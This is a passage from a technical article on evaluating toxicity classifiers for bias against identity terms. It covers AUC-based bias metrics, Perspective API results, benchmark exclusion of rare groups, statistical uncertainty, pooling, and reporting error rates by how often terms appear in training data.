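The same classifier has a pinned AUC of 0.90 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. The AUC of 0.70, the one AUC that reflects the false positives, makes up 25% of the first score but only 11% of the second. The pinned AUC can therefore understate the problem for a term that appears mostly in toxic comments.

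The flaw matters most for real comments, because the share that is toxic varies so much across identity groups. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) rejected pinned AUC for this reason in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*. In their data, 5.6% of comments about Christians were toxic, compared with 19.7% of those about Black people. The flaw should not affect the original results on template sentences, since every term appears in the same templates.

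### Measures that separate false positives from misses

Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with five measures. Three are AUCs that each compare one set of toxic comments with one set of harmless comments, so they aren't affected by the share of comments about a group that are toxic. In the measures' names, "subgroup" means comments about the group, "background" means all other comments, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

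| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Likely error if the value is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | Confusion of toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Other comments | About the group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | About the group | Other comments | Misses for the group |

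In the smaller example, both words have a subgroup AUC of 1. "Short" has a BPSN AUC of 0 and a BNSP AUC of 1, which indicates false positives. "Tall" has the reverse, which indicates false negatives. Pinned AUC is the same for both words.

The other two measures are the average equality gaps, which compare harmless comments with harmless ones and toxic comments with toxic ones:

negative gap = P(a harmless comment about the group scores above another harmless comment) − 1/2

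The positive gap is the same calculation for toxic comments. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5. A value above zero means comments about the group tend to score higher than other comments of the same kind, and zero means neither set tends to score higher.

The gaps can detect shifts that are too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. In one of the team's simulations, a slight upward shift left all three AUCs at 0.99 or higher, but both gaps were 0.42. Such a shift can still cause errors if the threshold is badly placed. For example, suppose harmless comments about the group score up to 0.5, other harmless comments score up to 0.3, and all toxic comments score above 0.6. A threshold of 0.55 makes no errors, but a threshold of 0.4 flags some harmless comments about this group and no other harmless comments.

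Even all five measures together can miss a difference. In another simulation, one group's scores were more spread out than the background scores but had the same averages, and the scores for toxic and non-toxic comments didn't overlap. The AUCs were all 1.0 and the gaps were almost zero. None of the measures gives the error rate at the threshold a site uses, so they can't replace false positive and false negative rates.

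An experiment with two BERT classifiers demonstrates how much a similar overall AUC can conceal. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained one on ordinary news comments and the other on the same number of comments with almost no mentions of identity. The second had a slightly higher overall AUC, 0.973 compared with 0.970. The results for comments about gay and lesbian people were quite different:

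| Measure | Ordinary training comments | Few identity mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.861 | 0.817 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.870 | 0.944 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.973 | 0.927 |

The classifier trained on few identity mentions produced fewer false positives on these comments but missed more of the toxic ones, and it was worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. This fits the earlier point that a classifier trained mostly on harmless comments tends to treat unfamiliar terms as harmless.

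Bikkanur and Zorian partly credit the balance of the training data, which they give as 13 harmless comments per toxic one in the second set and 5 in the first. But the 5 covers only comments about identity groups. Their published counts imply about 11.5 for the whole first set, so the two sets were much closer in overall balance than they suggest.

### Two early versions of Perspective API

Borkan and colleagues used the measures in 2019 to compare the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw had trained the sixth with extra harmless texts, following the balancing method of Dixon's team. The table gives results on template sentences for seven of the 50 terms.

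| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative gap, version 1 | Negative gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

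The subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all these terms in both versions, which hid the problem almost completely. The first version usually gave harmless sentences containing "homosexual" higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences containing other terms. The sixth version largely corrected this.

The negative gaps are less encouraging, since they hardly changed for "gay" and grew for "queer", "bisexual" and "black". In the sixth version, a harmless sentence with "bisexual" scored higher than one with another term about 91% of the time. The classifier could now separate these sentences from toxic ones, but a site with a low threshold might still have flagged them more often than other harmless sentences.

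The sixth version was better on most measures for real comments under 100 characters, the length range where Jigsaw had added the most training texts. Results for real comments of all lengths changed much less. The measures for short comments about Black and Asian people didn't improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless texts for those groups.

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and outside researchers won't be able to repeat such tests after that.

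### How evaluation rules drop rare groups

Many evaluations exclude groups with few test examples. Borkan and colleagues reported results on real comments only for identities with more than 100 short comments. Shah and colleagues required 25 test texts per group. These minimums keep researchers from drawing conclusions from a handful of texts, but they also exclude the groups most likely to be rare in the training data.

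Jigsaw used a higher minimum in a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. The bias part of the score covered only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set. Raters had labelled the comments for about two dozen identities, and nine qualified: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. The excluded identities included transgender, bisexual, Hindu, Buddhist, Asian and Latino.

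Because of this exclusion, errors on these groups barely lower the overall score. Jigsaw's released comments include 2,499 about transgender people, roughly 2,000 of them harmless. Suppose the test set had the same mix and none of these comments mentioned a scored group. A classifier that rated all the harmless ones as more toxic than every toxic comment would lose less than 0.001 from a maximum score of 1.

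For the nine scored identities, the competition used a power mean, which gives more weight to low values than an ordinary average does:

M = ((m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m₉ᵖ) / 9)^(1/p), with p = −5

Here m₁ to m₉ are the values of one measure for the nine identities. If eight are 0.95 and one is 0.75, the ordinary average is 0.928 and the power mean is 0.908. The final score gives equal weight to the overall AUC and the power means of subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC:

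score = 0.25 × (overall AUC + M_subgroup + M_BPSN + M_BNSP)

If one group's BPSN AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the final score drops by only about 0.01, even though the power mean penalizes a bad result for one group more than an ordinary average would.

The competition also appears in MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of how well AI agents do machine learning. Its grading file, *grade.py*, uses the same formula but first converts every submitted score to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. The result therefore depends on the threshold, which AUC is meant to avoid. A classifier that ranked every comment perfectly but scored them all below 0.5 would get a final score of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

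Some benchmarks merge small groups instead of dropping them. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for classifiers that face changing data, includes a version of Civil Comments with eight identities. It combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and all remaining religious identities into "other religions", and five identities into "LGBTQ". The larger groups allow more precise estimates. "Other religions", for example, has 2,980 harmless and 520 toxic comments in the test set.

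Even a precise score for the merged group can hide errors on its smaller subgroups. Suppose 60 of the 2,980 harmless comments are about Hindus. If accuracy on those 60 falls from 90% to 40%, the classifier makes 30 more errors, but accuracy on the merged group's harmless comments falls by only one percentage point. The eight identities also leave out Asian people, Latino people and people with disabilities, so errors on comments about them affect only the overall score.

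The usual *WILDS* summary is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, with toxic and harmless comments about each identity counted separately. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) is one of the papers that still use it. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the worst group was harmless comments about Black people, with an accuracy of 44.0%, which means the classifier flagged 56% of them as toxic.

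Worst-group figures are comparable only if the groups are the same. Lees and colleagues reported 94.0% overall and 81.8% for the worst group with mT5-small, but their worst group was the lowest of eight identities, apparently without separating toxic from harmless comments. Separating them can make a large difference. For example, *WILDS* has 3,210 harmless and 1,216 toxic test comments about LGBTQ people. A classifier that got 92% of the harmless ones and 50% of the toxic ones right would be about 80% accurate on the identity as a whole, but 50% accurate on its worst group, the toxic comments.

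Testing on smaller groups can reveal more errors. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) started with the usual 16 groups and added 56 for pairs of identities, such as harmless comments that mention both women and Black people. The worst-group result fell for every training method it compared. Part of that fall may not reflect a real weakness on these combinations, because adding groups can never raise the worst result and small groups produce more extreme results by chance.

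### When a single score is useful

Single scores make it much easier to compare models, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge. They report 100 numbers per classifier for just 20 terms on the template test. Someone choosing among ten classifiers would have 1,000 numbers to weigh, and could probably find a few that favour any given classifier. A development team also needs a fixed rule for deciding which version to keep, and it's hard to set a target without a single score.

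Average accuracy over texts is the right figure for estimating the total number of errors if the test texts resemble those the classifier will handle. It gives little information about which groups those errors affect. A power mean or an average over terms is a better target if the aim is to avoid very poor results for some groups.

Small samples also make it necessary to combine texts. Five texts with "genderfluid" are far too few to estimate accuracy on that word, but the 200 texts with rare terms in the opening example are enough to estimate roughly that their combined accuracy is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The next step after a single score is therefore to group terms by frequency, which doesn't require a reliable figure for every word.

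A published overall score should come with the averaging method, the identities that the test excluded or merged, and separate results for rare terms, with the number of texts for each. Those results should include false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use, because accuracy alone can't distinguish a classifier that flags harmless texts mentioning a group from one that misses abuse aimed at it. In the opening example, one separate figure for the 200 texts would have shown the fall from 60% to 40%.

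## How to measure and report accuracy by term frequency

To report accuracy by term frequency, an evaluator sorts identity terms by how often they appear in the training data and measures the errors on each group of terms. The work has six steps:

1. Choose the terms, including rare ones and ones the classifier has never seen.
2. Count the training texts that contain each term, and record the term's toxic share.
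3. Sort the terms into frequency bands.
4. Test every term in the same template sentences, then in natural text.
5. Calculate false positive and false negative rates for each band, with their uncertainty.
6. Estimate the rates for single terms, and check how well count and toxic share predict the errors.

### Choosing and counting the terms

Suppose a developer wants to test a toxicity classifier trained on 100,000 news comments, 10% of them toxic. The developer needs terms across the full range of frequencies, say ten in each of five bands. It is better to draw them at random from a long list than to choose words already known to cause errors, which would make the classifier look worse than it is and leave other problems undiscovered. A few made-up words can serve as a control for unfamiliarity.

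*TIDE* is a useful source because its list includes grammatical variants and common misspellings. It covers only ethnicity and nationality, religion, and gender and sexuality, so terms for disability and age have to come from elsewhere. Members of the identity groups can also suggest terms. In *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection*, Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested two classifiers for the game company Ubisoft and had four members of its employee resource groups review the terms and propose others.

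Any list of terms goes out of date. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues audited a classifier at Twitter and recommend regular audits because the way people use words changes (*A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, 2022). A developer can keep a fixed core of terms to make results comparable from year to year, and add new terms at each audit. The counts also need a date, because new training data can move a term into another frequency band.

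The crudest way to count a term is to search for its letters, but a search for "asian" also matches "Caucasian", and one for "pan" matches "Japan". Matching whole words worked better in *TIDE*'s tests, with an F1 score of 91.1%. Matching dictionary forms, so that "Hindus" counts as "Hindu", did equally well. The researchers also tried filters that keep a word only if it describes a person, as "black" does in "black woman" but not in "black car". These filters missed more genuine mentions and lowered the score.

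For an ambiguous word, reading a sample may be safer than filtering. If 1,000 comments contain "straight" and 12 of 100 randomly chosen ones are about sexuality, then about 120 of the 1,000 use the word in that sense. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be from 70 to 200.

Spelling variants of a term should be counted both separately and together. The training data may contain "non-binary" 40 times and "nonbinary" only 5 times, and a tokenizer may split the two differently. A comment containing "Black women" should count towards the phrase and each of its two words, because the classifier can learn from all three.

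If the training data is secret, as Van Dorpe and colleagues note of Perspective API's full dataset, an outside evaluator can count terms in a similar public corpus and name that corpus next to the counts. Civil Comments could be used for a comment classifier, and Common Crawl for a prompted language model. These counts work fairly well for wide bands, since most terms stay in the same band even if their counts are off by a factor of two. But a term missing from the public corpus may still appear in the secret one. Developers could solve the problem by publishing each term's band, without releasing any texts.

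The toxic share belongs next to each count. For a rare term, "2 of 3" is more informative than "67%".

### Frequency bands

Terms can be conveniently grouped into bands of 0, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more training examples. The bands get wider because 50 extra examples probably make a large difference for a term that has 5 and almost none for one that has 5,000. The evaluator should set the limits before looking at the errors, because it's easy to find limits afterwards that produce a neat trend.

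Terms with a count of zero need their own band, because the classifier has no labelled examples of them, so their toxic share is undefined. An evaluator who also has pretraining counts can split this band into terms that are common on the web and terms that are rare there.

Reporting results only by band can hide large differences between terms. In Dixon's Wikipedia comments, "homosexual" and "muslim" would both fall in the band from 100 to 999, but "homosexual" had the sixth-highest false positive rate of 50 terms and "muslim" the 29th. A report should therefore list every term's results, count and toxic share in an appendix.

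### Building the test

The developer writes 20 harmless and 20 hateful template sentences and puts all 50 terms into each, which gives 2,000 sentences. Each band has 200 harmless and 200 hateful sentences. The templates must be the same for every term, because in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* most gaps in false positives shrank towards zero once only the term varied.

Templates also have to fit the grammar of the terms. Van Dorpe and colleagues at Ubisoft used separate slots for adjectives, singular nouns and plural nouns. Even when the grammar fits, swapping a term can change whether a sentence is toxic, since "you look gay" is more likely to be an insult than "you look young". People should therefore label each finished sentence rather than each template. Van Dorpe's team generated 16,008 chat lines, too many for its four annotators. The annotators labelled 1,363 lines, and a statistical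 model trained on those labels predicted labels for the rest, so some apparent classifier errors may be labelling errors.

Templates contain little of the sarcasm, slang and quotation found in real posts. Singh and colleagues also warn that synthetic sentences may not resemble the texts a classifier is used on. In real posts, however, the effect of a term is hard to separate from the effects of topic and tone. If a classifier makes errors on a term in both templates and real posts, the term is probably the cause. If it makes them only in real posts, something else in the posts is more likely the cause.

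The natural texts should be a random sample of those that contain the term. Selecting texts with high classifier scores finds abuse more quickly, but it also picks out the harmless texts that the classifier is most likely to flag. Random sampling is difficult for rare terms because few texts contain them, and most of those are harmless. If 10% of texts with a term are toxic, the developer needs about 200 texts to get 20 toxic ones.

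Even test sets drawn from Twitter can have few examples of some words. Yee and colleagues had 4,420 test tweets with "women" but only 165 with "lesbian", 24 of them abusive. Their estimates varied more for words with fewer test tweets, and they advise collecting extra test data for rare keywords.

### How uncertain a rate is

A rate based on 20 sentences is very rough. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well:

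(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the classifier gets 12 of 20 sentences right, p is 0.6 and z²/n is about 0.192. The interval is then (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or about 39% to 78%. If it gets 120 of 200 right, the interval is about 53% to 67%.

The Wilson interval also works when there are no errors. If the classifier flags none of 20 harmless sentences, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were certain.

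Both formulas assume that the texts are independent, but those in a band aren't quite independent. The band's 200 sentences use only ten terms, and a classifier that wrongly flags one sentence with a term is more likely to flag others with the same term. The formula for texts by the same writer also works here. If r is 0.05, the 200 sentences have an effective count of about 103, and the interval for 60% widens to about 50% to 69%.

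*evalstats*, the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This is a sensible minimum for percentages, but a report should still include the raw numbers for terms below it so that the rarest terms don't disappear.

### Why small samples exaggerate differences

Even if a classifier treated all terms equally, the measured rates would differ by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this makes differences between groups look larger than they are. For the variance, a standard measure of spread, they give an exact formula:

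expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average sampling variance

In one of their simulations, 100 groups all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each has 50 test items. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.0032, so the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points from sampling alone. The highest and lowest measured accuracies would typically be nearly 30 points apart.

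Rare terms usually have fewer natural test texts, so their measured accuracy varies more by chance. If the true accuracy is 80% for every term, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 12.6 points for terms with 10 texts and 2 points for terms with 400. An evaluator could easily conclude that the classifier treats rare terms much less evenly than common ones, even though its true accuracy is the same for all of them. The gap between the best and worst term also tends to grow with the number of terms, so a frequency band with 40 terms will usually have a wider gap than one with 10.

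Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average sampling variance. Suppose four terms have false positive rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, measured on 20 harmless texts each. The variance of these rates is 0.0167, which is a standard deviation of 12.9 points. The average sampling variance, estimated from p(1 − p)/n for a term with rate p and n texts, is 0.0088. Subtracting it leaves 0.0079, so the true rates probably have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The correction is too small if many terms have no errors, because p(1 − p)/n is zero for those terms, even if they have only five texts each.

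Evaluators often use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty about the corrected variance. It draws many new samples from the test results and recalculates the variance for each, but this resampling adds a second round of noise. In the simulation with 100 identical groups, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after one correction. When Lum and colleagues corrected for both rounds, the intervals contained it 99.7% of the time.

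The correction can reverse a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its rate of correctly identifying high earners seemed to differ clearly between age groups and between racial groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### Pooling terms without hiding them

One simple way to estimate the error rate on a rare term is to use only the texts with that term, but the result is noisy. Another is to give every term the overall average error rate. *SureMap* (2024) notes that this average is biased unless all the true rates are equal, but that it can still do well with small samples because it varies much less.

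Hierarchical models combine the two:

pooled rate = band average + (term's own rate − band average) × n / (n + m)

This has the same form as the smoothed word score described earlier, but the data now determine m, which is the variance of single results within a term divided by the variance of the true rates between terms. If the true rates differ greatly between terms, m is small and each term's estimate stays close to its observed rate.

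Suppose a band has an average false positive rate of 20% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then m is 0.16 / 0.01, or 16.

| Harmless texts with the term | Flagged | Term's own rate | Weight on its own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.24 | 30% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.56 | 31% |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.93 | 39% |

The term with five texts has the highest unpooled rate but the lowest pooled rate. If its true rate is 60%, pooling understates it by half. A report should therefore print the raw numbers next to the pooled rate.

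Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested this kind of pooling on a model that predicts hospital readmission. They divided 5,000 patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Pooled estimates were much closer to the truth than estimates made separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

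Herlihy and colleagues' own method, structured regression, bases each group's estimate partly on data from other groups, with more weight on similar ones. Applied to identity terms, it could draw an estimate for "Sikh" partly from other religious terms. The model also includes an adjustment for each individual group, which a penalty keeps at zero unless the data support it. With no penalty, the method estimates each group separately, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same average. Herlihy and colleagues choose the penalty by testing how well each setting predicts held-out data.

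Pooled estimates can look more certain than they are. An earlier method, *Model-based metrics* (2021), also borrows information from similar groups, but in the hospital test its intervals were too narrow and missed the true values too often. The intervals from structured regression were reliable and up to 20% narrower than those from separate estimates. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that a standard hierarchical model of school test results understated its uncertainty, most of all for the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, with about two students per state.

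We can calculate how much information an estimate for one group borrows from other groups. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) examined a medical trial with ten disease subtypes, each with 2 to 29 patients. Under full pooling, the estimate for each subtype carried as much information as 54 to 78 patients would, so nearly all the information about a subtype with two patients came from the other subtypes. Likewise, a fully pooled accuracy estimate for an identity term with two test texts would rely almost entirely on texts about other terms.

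Wide intervals don't show that a classifier treats groups equally. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences in false negative rates between groups, but concluded that their samples were too small to tell whether the rates differed.

### Relating errors to count and toxic share

Bands give a rough picture of how errors change with frequency. A regression can use every term's exact count and separate the count from the toxic share:

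log-odds of a false positive = a + b·C + c·S + d·C·S + template effect + term effect

C is the base-10 logarithm of the term's count plus one, minus the average of that logarithm over all terms. S is the term's toxic share minus the toxic share of the whole dataset. The template effect accounts for sentences that the classifier tends to flag whichever term they contain. The term effect accounts for differences between terms that the count and toxic share don't explain. A second regression models misses on hateful sentences in the same way.

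*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends models of this type for AI benchmarks. The models can also estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. The UK's AI Security Institute offers a similar framework, HiBayES, for test results with several levels, such as questions within subject areas.

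Suppose the developer finds b = −0.4, c = 2.5 and d = 3. For a term with an average toxic share, a tenfold higher count multiplies the odds of a false positive by e^−0.4, or 0.67, which would lower a rate of 20% to 14%. For a term with a toxic share of 60%, where S is 0.5, the exponent is −0.4 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.1, so a tenfold higher count triples the odds. The smoothed word score predicts this pattern. Without the C·S term, the two effects could cancel out and make the count seem irrelevant.

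A term with a count of zero has no toxic share, so the developer can set S to 0 for it. A term with three examples has a very unreliable share, and using it directly would make the estimated effect of toxic share less accurate. The smoothed estimate works better for such terms.

Each regression has 1,000 sentences but only 50 counts, and more sentences per term can't make up for having so few terms. With 50 terms, a correlation between count and error rate has to be stronger than about 0.28 to be distinguishable from zero.

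The coefficients describe associations, and several things could produce them. Common terms tend to be older and to name larger groups. They also tend to have higher counts in the pretraining data, so a coefficient for the labelled count may partly reflect pretraining. Adding the pretraining count to the regression helps only if the two counts aren't too closely correlated across terms. To find out whether the labelled examples cause the errors, the developer has to add or remove some, retrain the classifier and test it again.

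Yee and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at Twitter. They retrained the classifier with about 46,000 additional tweets, most of them harmless, that contained chosen keywords. The classifier became better at ranking harmless tweets below abusive ones for some keywords and worse for others. The team found no significant correlation between these changes and the number of training tweets with a keyword, the share of those tweets that were abusive, or the growth in their number.

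This result gives reason not to expect count and toxic share to predict how well a repair will work, but it doesn't rule out an effect. With 33 keywords, the team could have missed a moderate correlation. They also added tweets in proportion to the number of harmless tweets each keyword already had, so the relative increase was probably similar for most keywords and could explain little of the difference between them.

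### A sample report

The table below uses invented data for the developer's classifier. A real report would also state the training corpus (here 100,000 news comments, 10% toxic), the date of the counts, the matching method and the threshold (here 0.5). The percentages in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, widened to account for similarity between texts with the same term (r = 0.05).

| Count in labelled data | Terms | Median toxic share | Test | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
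|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | Templates | 36 of 200: 18% (12–27%) | 70 of 200: 35% (26–45%) |
| | | | Natural text | 12 of 100: 12% (6–22%) | 4 of 9: too few for a rate |
| 1–9 | 10 | 10% | Templates | 30 of 200: 15% (9–23%) | 64 of 200: 32% (24–42%) |
| | | | Natural text | 20 of 200: 10% (6–17%) | 9 of 20: 45% (25–66%) |
| 10–99 | 10 | 12% | Templates | 44 of 200: 22% (15–31%) | 48 of 200: 24% (17–33%) |
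| | | | Natural text | 64 of 400: 16% (11–23%) | 24 of 60: 40% (27–54%) |
| 100–999 | 10 | 25% | Templates | 52 of 200: 26% (18–35%) | 34 of 200: 17% (11–25%) |
| | | | Natural text | 88 of 400: 22% (16–30%) | 36 of 120: 30% (21–41%) |
| 1,000 or more | 10 | 11% | Templates | 16 of 200: 8% (4–15%) | 30 of 200: 15% (9–23%) |
| | | | Natural text | 28 of 400: 7% (4–13%) | 13 of 50: 26% (15–41%) |

Misses become less common as the number of training examples containing a term rises, but false positives don't. False positives are most common for terms with 100 to 999 examples, which also have the highest share of toxic examples. Adding harmless examples of those terms would probably reduce false positives, while terms with fewer than ten examples mainly need more examples of abuse. The classifier misses more abuse in natural text than in templates, perhaps because real abuse is less direct.

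The appendix could change this interpretation. For example, 14 of the 52 flagged sentences in the 100 to 999 band might come from the 20 sentences for a single term, in which case the combined rate for the other nine terms would be only 21%.

Frequency also doesn't measure harm. Suppose a site receives a million harmless comments a year with terms from the most common band and 2,000 with terms from the zero band. At the natural-text rates in the table, the classifier wrongly flags 70,000 of the comments with common terms and 240 of those with zero-band terms. Far more people who use the common terms are affected, but someone who uses a zero-band term is more likely to have a comment flagged. Lum and colleagues similarly point out that measuring a gap can't establish whether the difference is acceptable or whether the evaluator chose the right groups.

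### Other ways to find the affected terms

An evaluator can also start from a classifier's errors and look for the words that predict them. Yee and colleagues did this for the Twitter classifier, which kept mildly abusive tweets from being recommended to people who didn't follow the author. They compared the classifier's decisions with human labels and trained a simple model to predict, from the words in a tweet, whether it was a false positive. Then they read the 350 words, out of 6,313, that most strongly predicted a false positive.

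The list included "gay", "muslim" and "transgender", as expected, but also reclaimed slurs, names of countries and words like "racist" that people use to object to abuse. A test based only on identity terms would have missed many of these. The method also needs no information about who wrote the tweets.

Keyword audits are weak on rare words. Yee and colleagues dropped every word that appeared in fewer than 0.02% of the tweets (20 in a sample of 100,000) to avoid unreliable results. They acknowledge that the method is best at finding widespread problems and may overlook serious ones that affect small communities. Keyword audits are therefore a good source of common terms for a frequency report, but they can't substitute for testing the rare terms in its lowest frequency bands.

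Van Dorpe and colleagues instead looked for over-sensitive terms by putting 46 terms into 22 templates typical of game chat. Each term's reactivity score is the average change in the predicted chance of a toxic label when the term is present. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means no effect. They also calculated scores for the human-based labels, since some terms do make a sentence more likely to be toxic. ToxBuster, in the table, is Ubisoft's own classifier.

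| Term | Human-based labels | Perspective API | ToxBuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3.9 | 16.1 | 13.0 |
| lesbian | about 0 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| black | 2.8 | 6.2 | 13.0 |
| trans | 3.0 | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| muslim | about 0 | 1.0 | 12.1 |
| canadian | about 0 | 0 | 10.8 |

Perspective reacted much more strongly to "gay" and "lesbian" than the labels justified. ToxBuster's main fault in this test was flagging too many lines overall. It flagged 88% of them, compared with 51% labelled toxic, which probably explains why its scores are high even for "Canadian".

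The comparison with human judgement is an advantage of this method, and an evaluator could add it to the template test. But reactivity scores don't include training counts, so they can't show whether classifiers are less accurate on rare terms. Evaluators should also report raw numbers with the scores. The published results list Perspective as flagging 13.8% of the lines, with an F1 score of 62.8%. But 51% of the lines were toxic, so a classifier that flagged so few could have an F1 score of at most 42%. One of these figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

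A third approach groups texts by how unusual they are, without choosing identity terms in advance. *Centering the Margins* (2023) applied it to 20,589 news comments. An algorithm compared how isolated each comment was with how isolated its nearest neighbours were, and marked the most isolated 5% as outliers. The researchers did this once for wording and once for the combination of groups the comments mentioned. The table shows how much larger the squared error of the toxicity scores was for outliers than for other comments.

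| Classifier | Unusual combination of groups | Unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 35.6% | 5.0% |
| ELECTRA, trained on HateXplain | 14.0% | 22.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on data by Vidgen and colleagues | −2.1% | 35.2% |

Rarity was associated with larger errors in five of the six comparisons, but the kind of rarity that mattered most depended on the classifier. The largest gap, 70.4%, was in Perspective's identity-attack scores for comments with unusual combinations of groups.

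Some of that gap may come from the comments themselves. Human raters scored identity attacks as 86% more severe in the outliers than in the other comments. Even a program that scored every comment 0 would therefore have a much larger squared error on the outliers. Reporting false positive and false negative rates separately would avoid most of this problem.

This approach can find combinations that a list of single terms would miss. The comments with unusual combinations mentioned 3.7 groups on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and they included more than half of the comments about Hindus and bisexual people. But the algorithm measures rarity within the test comments, and a comment that is unusual there could still have thousands like it in the classifier's training data. Measuring the effect of training frequency therefore still requires counts from the training data.
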